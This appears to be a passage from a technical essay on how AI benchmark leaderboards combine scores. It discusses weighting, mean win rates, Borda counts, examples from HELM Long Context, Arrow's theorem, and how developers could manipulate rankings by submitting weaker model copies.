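Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. The index is meant to measure a broad ability that is useful across many tasks, and it gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry "the most signal", meaning the most information about the ability the benchmarks share. A benchmark whose scores vary independently of that ability gets a shallow slope and a high noise level in the fit, so it hardly affects the index. The statistical model also requires every slope to be positive, so if stronger AI models did worse on some test, the fit could only treat the pattern as noise. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized AI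 model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

### When most tests measure one ability

Defenders of composites can argue that weights hardly matter, because most tests measure the same general ability. If every component ranks the models in nearly the same order, any weighted average of them will too, whichever component dominates.

There is strong evidence for such an ability. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, mostly with tools and several steps per task. They ran each model with two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools), which gave 16 combinations. In a principal component analysis, a single factor explained most of the variation in scores. When they picked benchmarks one at a time to cover the rest, 12 were enough for every remaining benchmark to have a rank correlation of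 at least 0.7 with one already chosen. Three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark were usually enough to reproduce its ranking closely, with a mean correlation of 0.92.

These results probably overstate how interchangeable benchmarks are for someone choosing among top models. The eight models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any test can separate models so far apart. The 16 combinations were also far from independent, because the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. Even with a rank correlation of 0.7, two tests would put about a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders if scores follow a bell curve.

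In HELM Long Context, switching from raw scores to z-scores raises the effective weight of En.Sum from 20% to 46%, yet the two composites correlate at 0.99. The defense therefore holds for the broad ordering of models but not for close comparisons, because the same switch moves GPT-4.1 mini from second place to fourth.

The gaps between models' scores can also change when their ranking barely does. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated model quality from benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices were falling for a given quality. Its main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test questions in training, left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it moved the price estimate by 0.49 log points a year because the gaps between models changed.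 Those gaps matter when a composite is used to measure progress or to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

General ability also leaves out differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra first led the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored 166 overall to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). And a top score doesn't establish that a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of employees.

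The defense fails completely for a component that doesn't follow general ability. Shi and colleagues found several benchmarks that the others predicted poorly, including FinanceAgent, on financial analysis, and LabBench, on biology research. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, also supplied independent information, although it was one of the easy benchmarks. A test's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether a composite can do without it. To build Harbor-Index, a set of 82 tasks from the larger collection, Shi and colleagues started with tasks that three leading models solved in at most a third of their attempts. A filter like that removes most of an easy test, even one that measures something the other tests miss.

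The effect on a composite can be extreme. Suppose nine capability tests correlate with one another at 0.8, and a tenth test, on refusing harmful requests, is unrelated to them. All ten have the same spread. The methods in this section treat the refusal test very differently:

| Method | Weight of the refusal test | Influence share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% | 1.5% |
| Equal influence shares | 23% | 10% |
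| Equal correlations with the composite | 45% | 45% |
| First principal component | 0% | 0% |

With equal weights, removing the refusal test would leave a composite that correlates at 0.99 with the original. The ranking is stable only because the refusal test had almost no influence on it to begin with, so the high correlation doesn't prove that the weights are unimportant. A model that is two standard deviations worse than a rival at refusing harmful requests can make up the difference by being 0.22 standard deviations better on each of the nine capability tests.

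## Ranking by wins instead of scores

Anyone who normalizes component scores has to decide how much a point on one component is worth compared with a point on another. Leaderboard builders can avoid that decision by counting only which model did better on each component, not by how much. HELM Classic and HELM Lite ranked models this way, by their mean win rate.

### Mean win rate and the Borda count

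A model's win rate on a component is the share of the other models that it beats there. Its mean win rate is the average of its win rates over all components. With $n$ models and $k$ components, the mean win rate of model $m$ is

$$W_m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats on component } j}{n-1}.$$

Liang and colleagues ranked models by wins in HELM Lite because the scenarios used different metrics, such as exact match for some answers and BLEU, a measure of word overlap, for translations. It is unclear what an average of such metrics measures, whereas a win means the same thing on any metric. Win rates also stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the models in order, so correcting En.MC for guessing doesn't change them. Counting errors instead of correct answers doesn't change them either, though it reorders the models under a geometric mean.

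If no models tie on any component, the mean win rate ranks them in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. If the components are the voters and the models are the candidates, a model's Borda points are its total number of wins. Dividing that total by $k(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of components and $n$ the number of models, gives the mean win rate. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the two orders may differ when models tie, because the methods may treat ties differently.

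Counting wins limits the influence of a component with widely spread scores. If no models tie, the win rates on every component are the same evenly spaced numbers, from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best. Every component therefore has the same standard deviation,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.316 for eleven models. A wide spread of raw scores no longer gives a component extra influence.

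An algorithm's win rate on any one of the 55 Atari games can't exceed 1, however far it outscores humans there. A single extreme result therefore adds at most 0.018 to its mean win rate.

Mean win rates cannot show whether models as a group have improved. Every win for one model is a loss for another, so the average over all models is always 0.5 if a tie counts as half a win. If every model on a leaderboard improved without changing the order on any component, all the win rates would stay the same. Liang and colleagues warned that a mean win rate has no meaning apart from the set of models compared.

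### The HELM Long Context table by wins

The table shows how many of the ten other models each model beats on each test, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | En.MC | En.Sum | MRCR | Mean win rate | Place by mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.72 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 9 | 0.70 | 3 |
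| Palmyra X5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.67 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 9 | 2.5 | 7 | 6 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Nova Premier | 4 | 7.5 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 0.49 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.49 | 8 |
| Nova Lite | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.18 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 10 |
| Nova Pro | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 11 |

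GPT-4.1 is first again, but Llama 4 Maverick is now second. GPT-4.1 mini was second on raw means, and Palmyra X5 was second on average z-scores. If ties count as losses instead of half-wins, the top three stay the same, and Palmyra X5 and GPT-4.1 mini tie for fourth.

The influence shares are 22.7% for SQuAD, 20.9% for HotPotQA, 20.1% for MRCR, 19.6% for En.MC and 16.7% for En.Sum. The two RULER tests, SQuAD and HotPotQA, together have 44% of the influence, which is close to their nominal weight of 40% and well below their 66% share in the plain mean. So counting wins removes most of their dominance, about as well as z-scores do.

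Unlike z-scores, win rates ignore the distances between models. Palmyra X5 leads Gemini 2.0 Flash, the next model on MRCR, by 0.040, the second-largest gap between neighbours on that test after one near the bottom. This lead helped put Palmyra X5 second overall on z-scores. By wins, the lead counts as only one place, so Palmyra X5 falls to fourth.

GPT-4.1 mini falls even further, from second place to fifth. Comparing it with Maverick test by test shows why. A plus sign favours Maverick.

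| Test | Difference in score | Difference in wins |
|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | −0.040 | −1.5 |
| RULER HotPotQA | −0.090 | −3.5 |
| ∞Bench En.MC | +0.070 | +5.5 |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | +0.001 | +1 |
| OpenAI-MRCR | +0.007 | +2 |
| Total | −0.052 | +3.5 |

Maverick leads on En.MC by less than it trails on HotPotQA, but it gains more wins on En.MC than it loses on HotPotQA because more other models score between the two on En.MC. Maverick leads by only 0.008 in total on En.Sum and MRCR, yet those two tests account for three wins of its 3.5-win lead.

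### Tiny gaps count in full

Maverick beats GPT-4.1 by 0.001 on MRCR, and GPT-4.1 beats Llama 4 Scout by 0.20 on SQuAD. Each result counts as one win and adds the same 0.02 to the winner's mean win rate.

Near-ties like the one on MRCR could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash score 0.214, 0.215 and 0.216 on the test's 100 items. Even if a model's item scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the standard error of its average would be 0.01, ten times the 0.001 gap between adjacent models.

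Such gaps can decide second place. If Maverick had scored 0.002 lower on both MRCR and En.Sum, it would have lost one win to GPT-4.1 and one to GPT-4.1 mini. Its mean win rate would have been 0.68, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.70. The same change would have lowered its mean score by only 0.0008 and left the ranking by mean score unchanged.

The value of a point also depends on how many models have similar scores. GPT-4.1 could give five more wrong answers on HotPotQA without changing any model's win rate, because it would still be ahead of GPT-4.1 mini. Three more correct answers on the same benchmark would move Gemini 2.0 Flash past three models and raise its mean win rate from 0.70 to 0.75.

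The problem is worst on a component where the models are all equally good. Their scores differ only by chance, but their win rates still run from 0 to 1. Suppose that four tests rank eleven models in the same order and a fifth ranks them at random. Two neighbouring models in that order are one place apart on each of the four tests, so the fifth test reverses them in the overall ranking if it puts the weaker model at least five places ahead. This happens to about 19% of neighbouring pairs, and another 6% tie. If the random test's scores were close together, it would disturb the ranking much less under a plain mean of scores.

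A builder can reduce the problem by treating differences within the noise as ties. ScandEval similarly penalizes a model only when it is significantly worse. Another option is to give more credit for larger leads, but the builder must then decide how large a lead earns full credit, so comparing wins no longer avoids the question of scale.

### Cohere Medium and the weaker sibling

Adding or removing a third model can reverse the order of two others in a ranking by mean win rate. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from an early version of HELM Classic, which compared 37 models on 16 core scenarios. OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL model held the first two places, and their order depended on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a weaker model.

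The two leaders must have been nearly tied, because in a table of 37 models, one model can change the gap between two others by only about 0.03. But Perlitz and colleagues argue that such reversals are to be expected, because developers often release one model in several sizes. The larger version tends to share the smaller one's strengths and beat it on every component, while a rival model from another company may beat the smaller one on only some.

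Perlitz and colleagues illustrate this with two models on three tests. Model X scores 10, 10 and 10, and model Y scores 12, 12 and 8. Y has the higher mean and wins two of the three tests. Then a weaker sibling of X joins with scores of 9, 9 and 9. X beats the sibling on all three tests, but Y loses to it on the third. Adding a second sibling with the same scores puts X ahead:

| Models compared | Mean win rate of X | Mean win rate of Y |
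|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| X, Y and one sibling of X | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| X, Y and two siblings of X | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The mean scores of X and Y stay at 10 and 10.67 throughout.

Including a smaller model doesn't always help the rank of a larger one from the same family. On HELM Long Context, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash each win two of the tests against the other and tie on HotPotQA. They also have the same number of wins against each of the other models except Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Maverick beats Flash Lite on all five tests, but Gemini 2.0 Flash loses to it on summarization, 0.151 to 0.155. Without Flash Lite in the table, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie for second place.

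### How a developer could exploit this

A developer who can add models to a leaderboard could deliberately submit weaker versions of their own model. Perlitz and colleagues describe someone submitting many near-copies that each make one more mistake than the original in every scenario, so the original would beat all of them in every scenario.

Suppose Google added a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash to HELM Long Context that scored 0.01 lower on SQuAD, HotPotQA and En.MC and 0.001 lower on En.Sum and MRCR. Gemini 2.0 Flash would gain five wins from the copy and Maverick only 3.5, which would put Gemini 2.0 Flash in second place. GPT-4.1 would beat the copy on four tests but lose on MRCR, 0.214 to 0.215, so each copy added would reduce its lead of eleven wins over Gemini 2.0 Flash by one. With twelve copies, Gemini 2.0 Flash would rank first, even though GPT-4.1 would still have the better score on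 four of the five tests.

This only works if the copies beat the rival on at least one component, because a rival that is better at everything gets as many wins from the copies as the original does. Stanford CRFM also chose the models for HELM Long Context itself, so a developer could not simply have submitted a dozen. Open leaderboards are more exposed to this. Gordienko and colleagues counted 4,507 models from 718 accounts in the Open LLM Leaderboard's results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. That leaderboard averages scores, so related models did not affect one another's ranks.

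Arena leaderboards such as LMArena have the same weakness. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, which gives each AI model a strength that predicts how often it beats each of the others. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) build on an earlier finding that this method implicitly ranks candidates as a Borda count would. They added up to ten copies of whichever existing model helped a chosen target most, using a dataset of more than 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. The target typically rose by one to seven places, and the largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. A copied model can help if it usually loses to the target and beats the target's rivals, even if it is unrelated to the target.

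*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studied the effect of adding copies of the target model. On the Expert, Multiturn and Coding leaderboards, a single copy could raise a model by around eight places on average. The effect was much smaller on some others, such as the Text leaderboard. The models that gained most were close in score to several others, so a slight rise in score moved them past many competitors. An alternative ranking mechanism in the study reduced the average benefit of a copy to about zero.

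### Why HELM went back to mean scores

HELM Capabilities switched from ranking models by mean win rate to ranking them by mean score in March 2025. Stanford CRFM explained that the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small variations in scenario scores that reverse the order of models. The Cohere Medium case illustrates the first problem, and the near-ties on MRCR illustrate the second.

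Ranking by the mean of raw scores solves the first problem completely and most of the second. Models with close means can still change places, but a tiny change on one test changes the mean only slightly. In a ranking by wins, the same change can make a model lose one or more wins.

Stanford CRFM could switch from ranking by wins to a mean score partly because HELM Capabilities used less varied metrics than HELM Lite. A point of dialogue quality still counts as much as a point of olympiad mathematics in the mean score.

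Switching to the mean score also restored the influence of components whose scores vary widely between models. Under the mean win rate, a model that came first on Omni-MATH would have got the same credit for a narrow lead as for a large one. The mean score takes the size of the lead into account, and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first overall primarily because of its Omni-MATH result. The new rule suits readers who consider a large lead in mathematics important, but not those who want each scenario to influence the ranking about equally.

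### The case for ranks that remains

Because one component can add only so much to a mean win rate, a developer gains less by training a model on a few of a benchmark's tasks. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put each model at the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training raises the model's score to 100% on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. The table gives the result for the median model on two benchmarks:

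| Ranking rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median score | 23 subjects (40%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 subjects (78%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

A made-up example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a model scores 0.65 on every task and the leader scores 0.80. Raising one task to 1.00 gains the model 0.35 on that task, so training on 43% of the tasks closes the 0.15 gap in average score. Now suppose the model beats half of the other models on every task and the leader beats 95% of them. The gap in win rate is 0.45, and coming first on a task gains the model only 0.50 on that task. It must train on more than 80% of the tasks to catch up, even allowing for the wins it takes from the leader.

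The advantage is less certain for models that are already close to the top. Training on at most five MMLU subjects could put 14% of the models first by mean score and 5% by mean win rate, but the confidence intervals overlap widely because the sample has only 22 models from a few developers. Gordienko and colleagues also proved that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in general. This offers little practical protection, since standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

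The calculation keeps the other models fixed, so it doesn't cover adding weaker models from the same family. The mean win rate is harder to manipulate than an average score by training on the test, but easier to manipulate by adding models. It suits a leaderboard whose makers choose the models but can't check what those models were trained on.

Ranks are also useful when metrics have no common unit. MTEB is a benchmark for text embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meaning. Its tasks range from grouping texts to finding relevant documents, and each type of task has its own metric. *MMTEB* (2025) ranks models on the multilingual version by a Borda count, with each task as a voter. It also reports average scores overall and by type of task, so readers can see whether a higher rank reflects a large difference or a tiny one.

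The Borda count still gives similar tests too much influence. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) points out that voting methods generally treat all datasets as equally relevant and ignore the correlations between them. Three of MTEB's four datasets for grouping French texts rank models so similarly that they form one cluster, which would get three of the four votes in a Borda count. For English, five of the nine datasets form one cluster.

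Merging related datasets into one component would reduce this effect, but the builder should first check which ones rank models alike. HELM Classic combined related datasets into scenarios before comparing models. Perlitz and colleagues found that datasets within a scenario agreed on model rankings no more than datasets from different scenarios, so the grouping did little to remove duplication.

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues ranked MTEB's models in 15 ways, combining five aggregation methods with three weighting methods, and repeated the rankings with only one dataset from each cluster. Only a small group of models stayed near the top across tasks, methods and choices of dataset. For grouping French texts, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b ranked highest with little variation, so someone choosing a model for that task could pick either without deciding whether to count wins or average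 scores. Multilingual-e5-large ranked low on the same task, and its rank varied widely with the method and the datasets.

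## What voting theory says a ranking rule can do

The mean win rate limits how much a component with widely spread scores can influence a ranking, but the presence of a third model can still reverse the order of two others, as Cohere Medium's did in HELM Classic. Voting theory, or social choice theory, studies whether any other rule could avoid such reversals. In a leaderboard, each component acts as a voter and each model as a candidate.

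### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem, first proved in 1950, covers rules that use only the order of the models on each component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions that seem reasonable for such a rule. With at least three models and two components, no rule of this kind meets all four, but a rule can meet any three, as the rules in the last column show.

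| Condition | What it requires of a leaderboard | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the orders on the components | Pairwise majority: A ranks above B if A does better on more components |
| Unanimity | If A does better than B on every component, A ranks above B | Alphabetical order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on which of them does better on each component | Mean win rate |
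| No dictator | No component settles the order of every pair, whatever the others show | Ranking by the coding test alone |

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapt a standard proof to benchmarks. A group of components is decisive if one model ranks above another overall whenever it does better on every component in the group. By unanimity, the full set of components is decisive. The proof shows that a decisive group of two or more components always contains a smaller decisive group.

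Split the decisive group into two parts, and suppose that the results for three models are:

| Components | Order of the models |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
| Second part of the group | C, A, B |
| All components outside the group | B, C, A |

A does better than B throughout the group, so A ranks above B overall. That leaves two possibilities for C:

1. A ranks above C. Only the first part has A ahead of C, so the first part has prevailed against all the other components.
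2. C ranks level with A or higher, and therefore above B. Only the second part has C ahead of B, so the second part has prevailed against all the others.

By independence, the part that prevailed would also prevail in any other table where the components divide the same way on that pair. Suppose it was the first part, on A against C. For any other model D, consider results in which the first part has the order A, C, D, while C beats both A and D on every other component. A ranks above C because the first part prevails, and C ranks above D by unanimity, so A ranks above D. This holds however the other components order A and D, so the first part alone determines that A ranks above D. Similar steps cover every pair, so the first part is decisive.

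Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive component, which is a dictator. A rule that meets the first three conditions therefore violates the fourth.

### Dictators and dominant components

Arrow's dictator settles the order of the models in every possible table of results, while a dominant component may do so only in the table at hand. In the made-up leaderboard of coding and reading, coding determined the order of all ten pairs of models. It was still not a dictator, because the same equal-weight average would have followed the reading test if the reading scores had ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 and the coding scores from 0.88 to 0.92.

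A weighted average has a dictator only if one weight is extreme. Suppose a coding test and a reading test have 100 items each. The smallest possible lead on coding is 0.01 and the largest possible deficit on reading is 1, so coding is a dictator only if its weight is above about 99%. In the made-up leaderboard, coding had a weight of 50%, so it dominated the ranking without being a dictator.

Zhang and Hardt suggest that an average violates the no-dictator condition when one task's scale makes the total mostly reflect that task. This is true only loosely, because a dictator in Arrow's sense must decide the ranking for every possible set of results. A rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions except independence and still let one component decide the ranking that a leaderboard publishes.

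### The way out through scores

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a mean score, because a mean uses the sizes of the gaps between models as well as their order. If model A leads on coding and model B leads on reading, the one with the larger weighted lead ranks higher. With fixed scales, the gap between two models' means depends only on their own scores, so no third model can affect their order. The mean also always produces a ranking, and it ranks one model above another whenever that model scores higher on every component.

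This solution requires points on different components to be comparable. Economists have disagreed about whether different people's welfare can be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks policies may be justified in using comparable measurements of welfare, while Arrow held that comparing one person's utility with another's has no meaning. Test scores are easier to compare than feelings because a proportion of correct answers has a clear definition, but that definition doesn't determine how many points of dialogue quality are worth a point of olympiad mathematics.

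Whoever sets the scales answers that question, and so affects which component dominates. Computing the scales from the models being ranked brings back the instability that the mean had avoided. For example, removing GPT-4.1 nano changed the order of the other models on HELM Long Context under min–max scaling. Only scales set without reference to the models avoid the theorem's limits completely.

### Diversity and stability in real benchmarks

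Arrow's theorem shows that a failure is possible but not how large it is likely to be. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure this on existing benchmarks, using one number for how much the components disagree and another for how far the ranking can move.

The first number is diversity. For $n$ components and $m$ models, let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all components and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

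$$D = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}.$$

Diversity is 0 if every component ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. HELM Long Context has a diversity of 0.32.

The second number, sensitivity, is the largest change in the ranking that an "irrelevant" alteration can produce. A benchmark is stable if its sensitivity is low. Zhang and Hardt use a different alteration for each of two types of benchmark:

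- For benchmarks that average scores, they replace some of the correct answers on each task with random labels. Every model's expected score then moves towards the same guessing score, so the models keep their order on that task but the gaps between them shrink.
- For benchmarks that rank by win rate, they start with the top 20% of models and add any selection of the remaining 80%. They then look at whether the order of the top models changes.

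An algorithm searches for the most damaging alteration. Because the search is approximate, the true maximum could be higher than the figures it finds. The study covers seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, including three from HELM. For averages, the results include:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of model pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
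| Open LLM Leaderboard, top 100 models | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE, nine language-understanding tasks | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE, its harder successor | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Diversity and the share of reversed pairs correlated at 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. When sensitivity was measured by the largest move, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. On more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move a top model at least half the possible distance. Zhang and Hardt conclude that benchmarks face a trade-off between diversity and stability.

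Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. Neither alteration can reverse the order of two models if one does better than the other on every task, so a benchmark whose tasks all agree must be stable. On HELM Long Context, one model is at least as good as the other on all five tests in 25 of the 55 pairs, so reweighting could reverse only the remaining 30. A benchmark whose tasks disagree can also be stable, because models with large overall gaps can keep their places.

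Randomizing labels may also not be an irrelevant change for benchmarks that average scores. Keeping a fraction $\alpha_j$ of the labels on task $j$ and randomizing the rest multiplies all score gaps on that task by $\alpha_j$, which is equivalent to changing its weight. The experiment allowed weights to differ by a factor of 100 or more. In the made-up leaderboard, randomizing 95% of the coding labels would shrink the gap between neighbouring models from 0.15 to 0.0075. The reading gaps of 0.01 would then be larger and would reverse the whole ranking. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which is a weakness only if the builder has no good reason for choosing them.

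Smaller changes in weight still affected the rankings. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least 10% of the labels on every task, the largest move on the real benchmarks was between 18% and 71% of the maximum. When they kept at least half, they could still reverse 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

The experiment reports worst cases for a limited set of benchmarks, and the authors had to estimate missing scores to calculate diversity for some of the win-rate leaderboards. It does not prove that every diverse benchmark must be unstable. A mean with fixed scales is perfectly stable when new models are added, however diverse its components are.

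### When pairwise majority gives a ranking

Pairwise majority meets the independence condition, but its results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles in HELM's results on MMLU's 57 subjects. They treated each subject as a separate vote, with metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters.

One cycle occurs on Formal Logic:

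| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length of answer in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever of these models a leaderboard puts first, another beats it on two of the three metrics.

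Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects (89%). For each subject, they searched every set of three metrics from a list of six: accuracy, running time, answer length in bytes, number of output tokens, log-probability and perplexity (the last two measure how well a model predicts text). They counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any of these sets. With 22 models, each subject has 30,800 combinations of three models and three metrics, so the result doesn't mean that 89% of ordinary comparisons are cyclic.

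They also tested the stability of average ranks, which order models the same way as the mean win rate. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them by average rank on accuracy, time and length, and added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15. On High School World History, adding a Llama 2 model moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. The Llama 2 model was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus, which therefore dropped one place on time.

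Majority voting works if the rankings follow certain patterns. Giving up the unrestricted domain, and accepting only results with such a pattern, makes Arrow's other conditions compatible. *Beyond Arrow* examines three patterns:

- Rankings are single-peaked if the models fit on a line such that each metric has one best point and gets worse in both directions from there. Model size could be such a line, with speed best at the small end and accuracy best further along.
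- Rankings are group-separable if every set of models divides into two groups that no metric mixes. Each metric places one whole group above the other, though different metrics may disagree about which group is on top.
- Rankings are distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two metrics disagree on at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns guarantee a majority ranking only when the number of metrics is odd. The economist Duncan Black explained why for single-peaked rankings. Suppose the metrics are ordered by where their best models lie on the line. The middle metric and every metric that peaks further right rank the middle metric's best model above any model to its left, and these metrics form a majority. The same argument covers models to its right. Removing that model and repeating the argument gives the second place, and so on.

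With three models, rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model is never last. On Formal Logic, each model is last on one metric, so the rankings are not single-peaked. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about the classic voting paradox, which has the same structure. On Human Aging, another MMLU subject, the rankings are single-peaked because the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is never last on accuracy, time or length. It beats both a later GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on two of the three metrics.

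Gordienko and colleagues tested the patterns on 83 sets of models and 42 sets of three to six metrics, a total of 3,486 combinations. The metrics were running time, answer length and four versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the text of an answer. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of combinations, group-separable in 34.7% and distance-restricted in 13.2%. At least one pattern held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of combinations.

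The results depended heavily on the metrics. The next table gives the share of individual subject rankings that fit each description, for sets of three metrics:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority gives a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two versions of accuracy, one of time or length | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, time and length | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

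The patterns are most common where the metrics are near-duplicates, and there almost any rule would give the same ranking. They are also more common when fewer models are compared. Even random rankings of three models on three metrics are single-peaked 78% of the time. In the HELM data, the single-peaked share was 93% with three models and 23% with nine.

Majority voting often produces a full ranking or a single winner even when the results fit none of these patterns. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 machine-learning datasets from OpenML, using accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only 4 datasets fitted a pattern, but 40 had a complete majority ranking, and on another 21 one classifier beat all the others. For the remaining 19, they recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every classifier outside it. This narrowed the choice on 18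 of them.

Adding a model can never change which of two existing models wins a majority, but it can create a cycle where there was a ranking. The guarantees also apply only within one subject. *Beyond Arrow* combines 57 subject rankings into one using another method, which picks the most central ranking, much as a median picks a central number.

### Four rules on the HELM Long Context table

The top five models on HELM Long Context provide a small example for comparing ranking rules. Like the mean win rate, the order-based rules below all limit how much a component can dominate because its scores are widely spread.

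| Rule | Second to fifth place | Limits dominance by spread? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw score | GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Palmyra X5, Llama 4 Maverick | No | Needs comparable scales |
| Condorcet winner | Does not rank them | Yes | Names at most one model, and sometimes none |
| Kemeny consensus | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Maverick tied, GPT-4.1 mini, Palmyra X5 | Yes | Slow to compute, and third models can matter |
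| Median rank | Maverick, GPT-4.1 mini, then Gemini 2.0 Flash and Palmyra X5 tied | Yes | Ignores a model's best and worst results |
| Partial order | Leaves all four unranked against one another | Yes | Often gives no answer |

A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model on a majority of tests. GPT-4.1 is one because it does better than each of the other ten models on at least four of the five tests. This supports its first place more strongly than its mean score alone, because changing the scale of the scores could not change which model does better on each test.

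The majority results for the next four models are much closer:

| Comparison | Tests won |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT-4.1 mini | 3–2 |
| Maverick against GPT-4.1 mini | 3–2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini against Palmyra X5 | 3–2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Maverick | 2–2, with one tie |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Palmyra X5 | 2–2, with one tie |
| Maverick against Palmyra X5 | 2–2, with one tie |

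Without GPT-4.1, the table would have no Condorcet winner. Some of the majorities are also fragile. For example, Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini only because it leads on En.Sum by 0.001.

The Kemeny consensus is the ranking that contradicts the fewest results, counting every pair of models on every test. The four models have 27 comparisons that aren't ties, and no ranking contradicts fewer than 12 of them, which is nearly half. The order Gemini 2.0 Flash, Maverick, GPT-4.1 mini, Palmyra X5 contradicts 12, as does the same order with the first two swapped. The order by raw means contradicts 14.

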